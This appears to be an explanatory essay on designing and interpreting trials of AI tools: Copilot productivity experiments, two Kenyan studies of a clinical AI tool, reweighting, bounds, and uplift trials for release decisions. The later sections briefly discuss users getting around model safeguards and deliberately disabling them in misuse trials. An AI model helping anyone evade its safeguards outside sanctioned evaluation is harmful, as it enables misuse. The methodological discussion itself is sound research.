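Some of the best field evidence comes from companies that gave a new tool to a random group of employees first. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three such experiments with GitHub Copilot, at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed third company. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26.08% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. According to the published abstract, each experiment was noisy and results varied between them.

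The companies ran these experiments as part of their ordinary business, so the data were not limited to people who had answered an advertisement. Cui and colleagues began with 1,746 people at Microsoft and removed 208 who were not software developers, 16 who had changed organisation and one who had already adopted Copilot. None of these exclusions depended on a developer's willingness to work without AI, which had distorted METR's second trial.

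The researchers had less control than in a trial of their own. MIT Sloan, the business school where some of them work, reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The registry entry for *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024) dates from October 2024, the same year a first version of the paper appeared, so it gives little assurance that anyone chose completed tasks as the main outcome in advance.

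### Offering a tool and requiring its use

Developers who got access to Copilot could choose not to use it, and the 26% is a complier effect, which estimates the gain among those who used it. A company that buys licences for everybody should expect a smaller average gain. If 60% of its developers use Copilot, and they would be as productive as the rest without it, the average gain is about 16%.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it, so developers who ignored it may have had less to gain. In many volunteer trials, researchers tell participants when to use the AI, so these trials can produce different results from a company experiment even with the same people.

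The company result also looks small next to the laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers with Copilot finished a web server in 55.8% less time. At that rate, a developer could write more than twice as many servers in a week. But suppose only 30% of her week goes on work of that kind, and the rest on meetings, reviews and planning that Copilot doesn't speed up. Her usual work would then take 0.3 × 55.8% = 16.7% less time, and she could complete about 20% more tasks a week. A large laboratory effect and a much smaller company effect can therefore both be correct, even if volunteers are no different from other developers.

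Counting completed tasks has its own weaknesses. If a developer goes from 10 tasks a week to 12.6, but each is 20% smaller because AI makes it easy to split work, the total work is almost unchanged (12.6 × 0.8 = 10.1). The count also omits the time colleagues spend checking her code and the work of repairing it a year later. It can miss benefits too, such as clearer documentation that makes the next developer faster.

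### A rollout without a lottery

Companies often introduce a tool in stages without randomly choosing who gets it first. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied such a rollout of an AI assistant for customer-service agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* explains that the method compares workers who have the tool with similar workers who don't have it yet, and reports that the assistant helped less experienced agents most.

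An invented example shows how such a comparison works.

| | Problems solved per hour before | Problems solved per hour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who get the tool first | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Agents still waiting | 2.4 | 2.6 | +0.2 |

After the first stage both groups solve 2.6 problems an hour, so comparing only these rates would show no benefit. But the first group started lower and improved by 0.6, while the second improved by 0.2. If both groups would have improved by the same amount without the tool, its effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 problems an hour.

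That assumption replaces random assignment, and it can fail. If the company gave the tool first to new recruits, who would have improved by 0.5 anyway as they learned the job, the real effect is only 0.1. Analysts can check whether the groups were improving at similar rates before the rollout, though this cannot show that they would have continued to do so. Comparing each new group with agents still waiting for the tool is also safer than comparing it with agents who already have it, because those agents may still be getting better at using it.

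### Two studies of one clinical tool

Two studies in Kenya tested almost the same AI tool in the same organisation, but their results seem to conflict. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. The tool shows green if it finds nothing of concern, yellow if it has advice, and red if it detects a serious problem.

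*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported fewer errors with the tool. A later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no significant difference in how patients fared.

| | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
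| Clinicians | 106, assigned by their employer | 103, who had agreed to take part |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, rankings and recognition from March | None beyond the tool itself |
| Quality of care, judged from records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool |
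| How patients fared | After eight days, 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it did not feel better | Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it |

Both studies were randomised. In the first, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool, although the study looks observational because Penda ran it as a project to improve its own services.

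The two studies' results also agree when one compares the same kind of outcome. In both, doctors who judged the written records without knowing who had used AI preferred the care given with the tool, but patients did not fare detectably better. The results appear to conflict when one compares the ratings of records in the first study with the patient outcomes in the second.

### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

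The doctors who rated the first study's visits saw only what the clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of doctors also agreed on whether a treatment contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

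Even a real reduction in errors may do little for the average patient. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they did not feel better. Most of the errors therefore did no harm that patients noticed within eight days. Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the later study, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better clinical reasoning may change their outcomes only slightly.

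A study needs very many patients to detect such a change. If the tool cut treatment failures by 13%, the same proportion by which it cut treatment errors in the first study, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 130,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, given that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%.

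The main result is also more favourable to the tool than the raw percentages suggest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of treatment failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). This is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients came from the clinics in different proportions. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI group, while Kawangware supplied 24 to the comparison group and 329 to the AI group. The invented figures below show how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

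| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 84 of 2,800 fail (3%) | 48 of 1,200 fail (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,200 fail (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 fail (1%) |
| Both clinics | 93 of 4,000 fail (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 fail (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but it appears harmful overall because more of its patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi, though Agweyu and colleagues did not show which clinics caused the reversal. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it is still compatible with no effect. The later study is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit to patients, but only weak evidence about whether there is a modest one.

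The patient figures from Agweyu and colleagues are more reliable than the first study's because they lost touch with only about 1% of their patients, while about 60% of the first study's patients did not respond to the follow-up call. If patients who had recovered were less likely to answer, both of the first study's percentages are too high.

### Encouraging people to use the tool

For the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians received training but no further encouragement. Penda found that they often ignored red warnings, so from March it had respected clinicians coach their colleagues every week. Managers also began telling each clinician how often she left a red warning unresolved and how she compared with her peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well.

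The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group. In the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings without displaying them, the share stayed at about 40%. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month and by 12.7% during the campaign.

Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence that encouragement matters. It probably does, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and clinicians had more time to get used to it. The larger reduction in treatment errors during the campaign could also be due to chance (a rough calculation from the published intervals gives p = 0.07), and the reduction in test-ordering errors was slightly smaller during the campaign than before it. Penda could have measured the effect of encouragement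 by randomly choosing which clinicians with the tool also received coaching.

The later study added no incentives to use AI Consult. Its experts judged about 92% of the 1,000 red warnings they reviewed to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases. The later study is probably more relevant to a health service that plans to install such a tool without coaching or encouraging staff to use it. If the service plans to coach staff every week, the first study is the better guide, because Korom and colleagues tested the tool together with coaching.

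The order of the studies may also have affected the second result. The second study began four days after the first ended, in the same organisation, and reassigned clinicians to groups. Its comparison group therefore probably included people who had just used AI Consult for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with a red warning on the model's first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which they interpreted as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool. If clinicians kept applying what they had learned after losing access, the second study would underestimate the difference between having AI Consult and never having had it.

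### Companies volunteer too

A field experiment that includes every employee of a company may still not generalise, because the company itself may be unusual. Firms with good records and committed managers are more likely to try a new tool and to let researchers measure its effects. The economist Hunt Allcott called this kind of problem site-selection bias. He found that early trials of an American energy-saving programme overstated its effect at the sites that adopted it later.

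Suppose an AI tool would raise output by 20% at 20 well-organised companies and by 5% at 80 others, an average of 8%. If half of the well-organised companies run an experiment but only one in 20 of the others does, there will be ten experiments with a 20% gain and four with a 5% gain. Their average is 15.7%, nearly twice the true average. Even if each experiment were perfectly randomised and included every employee at the company, their average would still overstate the gain across all 100 companies.

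Penda is an unusual site. It has used electronic records since 2017 and had already raised its clinicians' compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% with an earlier, simpler system. Korom and colleagues call it a "particularly strong setting" for digital tools, which suggests that other clinics might benefit less. But Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda's high standards leave less room for improvement, so clinics with lower standards might benefit more. Only repeating the study elsewhere could show which of these matters more. The direction of site-selection bias is often as uncertain as the direction of volunteer-selection bias.

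### Choosing, sharing and counting

Employees choose how much to use a tool even when their company assigns it at random. Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended in green. This is useful evidence that the warnings identify real problems, but it does not show that following a warning halves the error rate. Difficult cases may produce both more warnings and more errors, and careful clinicians may be more likely to respond to warnings.

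Spillover and contamination, which usually make an AI tool look less useful than it is, also occur in field studies. One Kenyan clinician reported that better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Agweyu and colleagues found that a software error had briefly given some of their comparison group access to the tool.

In software development, an AI tool can look more useful than it is because colleagues affect each other's work. Suppose developers with AI complete 12 tasks a week instead of 10, but colleagues without AI have to review the additional code and so complete nine instead of 10. The AI group then appears 33% more productive, but if the groups are equal in size, the company's output has risen by only 5%. Assigning AI to whole teams rather than individuals would keep most of this reviewing within one group, but it would leave fewer independent units to compare.

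Most of the records that make field studies cheap were not designed to measure productivity or health. Maier and colleagues avoided counting lines of code where they could, because AI can add redundant ones. Asking people directly isn't always better. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that some patients were satisfied because they got a medicine, whether or not they needed it. If so, a tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could look worse by this measure.

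### Volunteering, realism and randomisation

Studies of AI differ in whether participants choose to join, whether they do their ordinary work and whether researchers randomise. These features are separate, and studies combine them in several ways, so "trials" and "field studies" don't each have a fixed set of strengths, though people often contrast them as if they did.

| Study | Did participants choose to join? | Was it their ordinary work? | Was access to AI random? |
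|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' web server task | Yes | No | Yes |
| METR's early-2025 trial | Yes | Yes | Yes, task by task |
| Company experiments with Copilot | No, but the companies did | Yes | Yes |
| Customer-service rollout | No, but the company did | Yes | No |
| First Kenyan study | No, but their employer did | Yes | Yes |
| Later Kenyan study | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gap between Peng and colleagues' result and the company experiments can't show how much volunteering matters, because the task and the outcome differed as well as the participants. The two Kenyan studies are a better comparison, since they share a tool, an employer and a type of work. But they differ in how strongly Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool, as well as in whether clinicians could decline.

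A company could isolate the effect of volunteering by asking all its developers whether they would join a trial, then randomly assigning all of them to work with or without AI, whatever they answered. Suppose 400 of 2,000 developers say yes. If AI raises output by 12% among those 400 and by 4% among the other 1,600, the average gain is 5.6%, while a trial limited to volunteers would have found 12%. Differences in the tool's version, the kind of work or the measure of output could not explain the gap, because these would be the same for everyone. Part of the gap might still arise because the volunteers used the tool more, which the company could check in its records. Saying yes is also easier than joining a trial, so the 400 would probably include some people who would have dropped out of a real one.

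## Extending a result to other people and reporting its limits

A company that randomly assigns access to AI among all its developers can measure the effect on people who would never have volunteered. Most researchers have results only for volunteers, plus some facts about everybody else, so they have to estimate the effect on the target population.

### Reweighting the volunteers

In an invented trial of an AI assistant, 80% of the participants are experienced AI users, compared with 30% of the target population. The researchers expected experience to change the assistant's effect, so they recorded each participant's experience before random assignment. They estimate the effect separately for experienced and less experienced users.

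| | Effect on success rate | Share of trial | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced AI users | +10 points | 80% | 30% |
| Others | +2 points | 20% | 70% |

They then average the two effects, using each group's share of the target instead of its share of the trial:

Trial average = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points

Target average = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points

This amounts to counting each experienced participant as 30/80 = 0.375 of a person and each of the others as 70/20 = 3.5 people. The estimate therefore relies heavily on the smaller group, which makes it less precise. If the trial has 2,000 participants and about half succeed, reweighting raises the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.6. A trial of 780 people drawn from the target population would be equally precise.

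Even with 2,000 participants, the researchers could not be sure that the effect depends on experience. The difference between the two groups' effects is 8 points, with a standard error of 5.6, so it could be due to chance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing such a difference requires about four times as many participants as testing the main effect.

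Separate groups become impractical when many traits matter. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 possible combinations, most of which would contain one or two of the 2,000 participants or none. Researchers then use statistical models, and Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, explain three ways to do so:

- **Modelling the outcome.** Researchers use the trial's data to predict how a person with given traits would do with and without the treatment. They apply the predictions to everyone in the target and average them.
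- **Modelling participation.** Researchers estimate how likely each kind of person was to join, and give more weight to participants who resemble the people who stayed out.
- **Combining the two.** In large samples, this "doubly robust" estimate is correct if either model is correct.

With only one trait, as in the example, all three methods give 4.4. With more traits, they can differ greatly in precision. In one of Dahabreh and colleagues' simulations, about 200 people from a population of 2,000 joined the trial, and joining depended strongly on their traits. The weighted estimates had 15 to 58 times the variance of the outcome model's estimates, and the combined estimates had 2 to 3.5 times. Every model in the simulation was correct, but with real data nobody knows whether the models are correct, which is the reason for combining the two approaches.

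The same tutorial applies these methods to a heart surgery trial that began in 1975. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to be randomised to surgery plus medical treatment or medical treatment alone, and 1,319 declined. Among participants with complete records, 17.4% of those assigned to surgery died within ten years, compared with 20.4% of those assigned to medical treatment alone, a difference of −3.0 percentage points (95% interval −8.7 to 2.7). After adjustment for age, angina, previous heart attacks and the condition of the heart and arteries, the estimated difference for the patients who declined was between −1.3 and −1.9 points, depending on the method. The intervals for these estimates were about as wide as the trial's, so they don't show that surgery would have helped these patients less. The results for the two groups were close partly because their recorded traits were similar.

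### When reweighting fails

Reweighting gives the right answer only if two conditions hold. First, people who joined the trial and people who didn't must not differ in any relevant way that went unrecorded, as Egami and Hartman's assumption about people requires. Second, every relevant kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the trial.

Dahabreh and colleagues call the assumption of no unrecorded differences "strong and untestable", since the trial has no results for people who stayed out. The assumption can still hold if those people do better or worse overall than participants, as long as the AI would change both groups' results by the same amount.

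This condition fails when people decide whether to volunteer based on how much they privately expect to benefit. Suppose half of the experienced users in the target expect AI to help them with the task and would gain 10 points, while the rest expect no help and would gain nothing. If only the first half volunteers, the trial finds an effect of 10 points for experienced users, but their average in the target is 5. The correct target effect is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 points, not 4.4. Researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because both halves have the same recorded experience. Selection can also make the estimate too low, as it probably did in METR's second trial, where some developers who expected large gains refused to work without AI. Researchers can ask people what they expect and adjust for the answers, but they won't have answers from people who ignore the invitation.

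Weighting cannot make up for a group with no participants in the trial. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes groups that are scarce in a trial from groups that could never have joined. If a group makes up 1% of the trial and 30% of the target, each member counts as 30 people, so a few unusual results can dominate the estimate. A larger trial would help with this. If the trial's rules exclude the group, researchers have to add assumptions about it or narrow the target. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) gives the example of a trial of testing for sexually transmitted infections that enrolled only men, although the target clinic population included women. The researchers could correct for differences in age but not in sex.

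Malicious users are missing from misuse trials in the same way. Researchers could argue that intent doesn't matter once skill, time and persistence are equal. Dahabreh and colleagues allow this kind of argument for people who were not eligible for a trial, for example if it recruited in only a few places but location doesn't affect the outcome. The argument is reasonable for one laboratory step, since the experimenter's motives don't affect whether a cell culture grows. It is much weaker for a whole attack, in which a determined person may keep trying after repeated failures, look for ways around a model's refusals and break the law to get materials. It is safer to limit the claim to law-abiding novices.

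Reweighting also changes only the mix of people. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) deals with trials in which taking part itself affects the outcome, perhaps because staff watch and encourage the participants. In such a trial, 4.4 points is the effect the target population would experience under the trial's conditions, which may differ from the effect of only giving the same people a login.

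### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If a group is missing, researchers can still work out the largest and smallest overall effects that are possible. Suppose the trial has no counterpart for 30% of the target, and the effect on the other 70% is 4.4 points. A success rate cannot fall by more than 100 points or rise by more than 100, so the overall effect must lie between these limits:

Lowest = 0.7 × 4.4 − 0.3 × 100 ≈ −27 points

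Highest = 0.7 × 4.4 + 0.3 × 100 ≈ +33 points

These limits require no assumption about the missing people, but they are too wide to settle most decisions. They also leave out the uncertainty about the 4.4.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by adding assumptions one at a time, so readers can see how much each contributes. For example, records from before the trial might show that 20% of the missing group succeed without AI. AI could then lower their success rate by at most 20 percentage points or raise it by at most 80.

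| Assumption about the missing 30% | Effect on them | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 to +100 | −27 to +33 |
| 20% succeed without AI | −20 to +80 | −3 to +27 |
| 20% succeed without AI, and AI does not lower their success rate | 0 to +80 | +3 to +27 |
| AI changes their success rate by −10 to +20 points | −10 to +20 | 0 to +9 |

The last row is the most useful but relies on the strongest assumption. A reader who thinks that AI could raise the missing group's success rate by 50 points should reject that assumption. Readers don't have to agree on a range if they instead calculate what would make the overall effect zero. AI would have to lower the missing group's success rate by about 10 points (0.7 × 4.4 / 0.3). A manager who finds that implausible can conclude that, leaving chance aside, the average effect is positive, without knowing its size.

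Researchers can treat unrecorded differences in much the same way. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) describes a method in which they specify how much results might differ between participants and non-participants with the same recorded traits, then correct the estimate by that amount. In the example of the hopeful volunteers, the correction is 5 points for experienced users and zero for everybody else, which lowers the estimate from 4.4 to 2.9. Researchers wouldn't know the right correction for experienced users, so they would try values from, say, 0 to 15. At 15 the target effect would be −0.1, so the conclusion that AI helps would hold unless the correction to experienced users' gain had to be about 15 points or more.

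The range should come from evidence where possible, and a range chosen to keep the result positive is useless. If people who needed three reminders gained 6 points less than people who signed up at once, a 6-point difference between participants and refusers is plausible, and a larger one is possible.

### Designs that reach people who stay away

Better data can replace some of these assumptions. In the earlier example of randomised recruitment payments, 20% of contacts would join for $50 an hour, and AI saved them 4% of their time. Another 20% would join only for $150, and AI saved them 16%. The remaining 60% would refuse both offers, so their savings are unknown. The average saving over all contacts is 4% if AI would save this last group nothing, and 13.6% if it would save them 16%. Offering $250 to another random group would show whether savings keep rising among people who require more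 pay to join.

The payments also provide a partial check for unrecorded differences. If eager and reluctant volunteers with the same recorded traits still gain different amounts, those traits don't capture everything that affects the gain. If they gain the same amount, reweighting is more credible, though people who refuse every offer could still differ.

In a preference trial, researchers randomise the people who will accept either condition, let the others choose, and follow everyone. The heart surgery study had this structure, which medical researchers call a comprehensive cohort study. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people agree to random assignment, 500 choose AI and 200 choose to work without it.

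| | Number | Succeed with AI | Succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept random assignment | 300 | 50% | 40% |
| Choose AI | 500 | 60% | unknown |
| Choose to work without AI | 200 | unknown | 45% |

If the researchers had followed only the 300, the average effect on all 1,000 could be anywhere from −67 to +73 percentage points. Following the other 700 as well shows how often people succeeded under the condition they chose, but not how often they would have succeeded under the other. The effect must lie between −40 and +60 points among those who chose AI, because 60% of them succeeded with it, and between −45 and +55 among those who chose to work without it, because 45% of them succeeded. This narrows the overall range to −26 to +44 points, half its previous width, without any added assumption.

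The difference between 60% and 45% cannot be taken as the effect of AI among people who chose for themselves, because programmers may choose AI according to how hard their work is. Heart patients who declined random assignment, and their doctors, chose surgery partly according to how ill the patients were. Among these patients, the blockage in one major artery averaged 48% in those who had surgery and 32% in those who did not. In the randomised groups, the averages were 36% and 35%.

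Researchers can also nest a volunteer trial in a larger group whose members they can list. Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019) show in *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* that this lets researchers estimate the effect on the whole group as well as on non-participants. For example, if 110 of a company's 2,000 developers join a trial, the researchers can send a questionnaire to a random tenth of the other 1,890. Each of the 189 people selected then represents ten non-participants. An outside team that combines 110 volunteers with a separate survey of 189 programmers doesn't know whether those programmers represent 1,890 people or 189,000, so it can estimate the effect on people like those surveyed but not the average effect for participants and non-participants together. This limitation matters little when the volunteers are a tiny part of the population.

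The company can test the reweighting directly by nesting the trial in a rollout that assigns AI access by lottery. Suppose the volunteers complete 12% more work with AI, and reweighting by experience and job lowers the estimate for all 2,000 developers to 9%. If the gain in the lottery is 6%, experience and job account for only half of the gap between the volunteers and the whole company, provided that the trial and the lottery differed only in who took part. The company then has good reason to distrust the same reweighting for outcomes that only the trial measured, such as how well developers understand their own code.

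### What a report should contain

Other researchers can reweight a result or put bounds on it only if the report includes the facts they need. Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* are useful here.

| What to report | Why it matters for extending the result |
|---|---|
| The target population, and how the sample compares with it overall and in each condition | Readers can see which groups are scarce or missing |
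| AI experience, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, measured before random assignment | Researchers need these traits for reweighting, and the assigned condition could change answers given later |
| Eligibility rules, supervision and setting | Readers can tell who could never have joined, and under what conditions the effect arose |
| Actual use of AI in each condition, with the intention-to-treat effect as the main result | A target population may use the AI more or less than the participants did |
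| Effects in groups chosen in advance | Searching many groups afterwards will often turn up a difference due to chance |
| Results under other reasonable assumptions | Readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one choice |
| Situations to which the result should not be applied | Readers are less likely to stretch it |

The guidelines also supply a template sentence for stating a result, with blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its interval, the comparison, and the length of the study. The template ends with where further evidence is needed. A claim that doesn't fit it probably goes beyond the data. The guidelines are new, and according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

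STREAM, a better-known standard, mostly doesn't cover these trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for how AI developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which test a model without a human user. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting how the study defined and recruited "novices", what AI training they received, whether the model's safeguards were on, how the researchers limited contamination, and what the study was too small to show. None of this advice counts towards a report's score. The criteria also rate only the reporting, so a badly designed benchmark could score full marks.

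Two of STREAM's ideas are still worth using in trials. First, developers should say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand. Second, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. That would suit misuse trials well because their tasks are often sensitive.

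Official guidance has a similar gap. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of nine countries and the European Union, leaves out human uplift studies, red teaming and the interpretation of results. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers must therefore show external validity without an agreed standard for reporting it in trials with people.

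### What one null result allows

In a hypothetical trial, 400 students with no relevant training spend two days on a hazardous planning task. Researchers randomly assign half of them to use only a search engine, and the other half to use a search engine and a commercial chatbot with its safeguards on. The success rate is 10% without the chatbot and 12% with it, a difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to +8). The developer wants to announce that the chatbot gives no meaningful help.

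| Claim | Does the trial justify it? |
|---|---|
| Among these students, the chatbot changed the success rate by an estimated 2 points (−4 to +8) over two days, compared with a search engine | Yes |
| The chatbot made no difference to these students | No, because a gain of 8 points would nearly double the success rate |
| The chatbot raised these students' success rate by less than 10 points | Yes, at the usual level of confidence |
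| Ordinary users would gain little on this task | Only with further assumptions about who they are and how they use the chatbot |
| Attackers would gain nothing | No |

The claim about 10 points is the most useful one about the sample because it rules out a gain of that size. The guidelines suggest doing this with equivalence tests, in which researchers choose in advance the largest effect they would regard as unimportant and check whether the data exclude anything bigger. That choice can decide the conclusion, since this trial rules out a gain of 10 points but not one of 5. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical safety rule that uses an uplift of 30 points as one of several signs of elevated danger. In the Active Site trial, where 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a gain of 30 points would have meant more than five times as many successes.

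The claim extends to ordinary users only under the conditions already described. The researchers could reweight the students by AI experience, but if all of them are under 25, the trial has no results for older people. The researchers would then have to argue that age doesn't change the effect, or report bounds on the effect. A trial that assigns the task also can't show how many people would choose to attempt it.

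A claim about worst-case misuse needs different evidence, because the average effect can be small even when a few people gain a great deal. Suppose the chatbot raises the success rate from 10% to 90% for 2% of people, perhaps those who know how to get around its safeguards, and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is then 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 percentage points, close to what this trial found. About four of the 200 students with the chatbot would benefit, adding only about three successes. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to recruit skilled users, switch the safeguards off or help participants around them, and allow much more time.

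### Using trials in release decisions

In a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research relies too much on benchmarks and red teaming. They want developers to routinely measure how much a model increases users' ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. This measurement is closer to what a release decision depends on, but trials with people take a long time.

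Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and four leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Luca Righetti, who helped to run that trial and co-wrote STREAM, therefore thinks a trial for every release is unrealistic. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models, while companies continue to run quick automated tests on every model. The trials would show how much the quick tests' scores mean for real users.

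The first few trials could not establish that relationship precisely. Suppose a model that scores 60 on a quick test gives novices an uplift of 5 points, and a later model that scores 75 gives an uplift of 12. A straight line through these points predicts an uplift of about 14 for a new model that scores 80. But if each trial's standard error is 4 points, the rise from 5 to 12 could easily be chance. The trials would be more useful as reference points. A model that scores no higher than one already tried is probably not much more dangerous to give to novices, provided that the test measures relevant skills. If a model scores far higher than any already tried, the company should treat its uplift as unknown.

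Timing is another weakness. If trials begin every six months and take three months to run and analyse, a model released just after one begins might not have a result for nine months. Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. After a worrying result, a company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. He also excludes cases where a model could cause intolerable harm before the next trial. Since safeguards can take months to develop, he wants companies to build them before a trial shows that they are needed and to think in advance about which results should trigger their use.

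Those triggers should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a trial leaves a 10% chance that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Stronger safeguards would do 1 unit of harm by refusing questions from legitimate biologists, and would prevent an expected loss of 50 units if the danger is real. The company should add them if the probability of danger is above 1/50, or 2%. A manager considering a coding assistant may face licence fees of 1 unit and a return of 2 units if the assistant works. She should buy it only if the probability that it works is above 50%. A 10% probability therefore justifies the safeguards but not the purchase, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

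The same reasoning applies to statistical thresholds. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. The stricter threshold protects the manager from paying for a useless tool. But a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005, and needs about 70% more participants to restore the 80% chance. A misuse trial could therefore miss a dangerous effect. The guidelines also advise against treating p-values as pass or fail, and for release decisions that advice is more useful than the threshold.

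Safeguards that block dangerous questions also block some research on vaccines and treatments. The figure of 50 units is a judgment that no trial can provide, so a company should publish it, or at least the reasoning behind it, alongside the trial's result. If the loss were 5 units instead of 50, the threshold would be 20%, and the same 10% chance of danger would no longer justify the safeguards.
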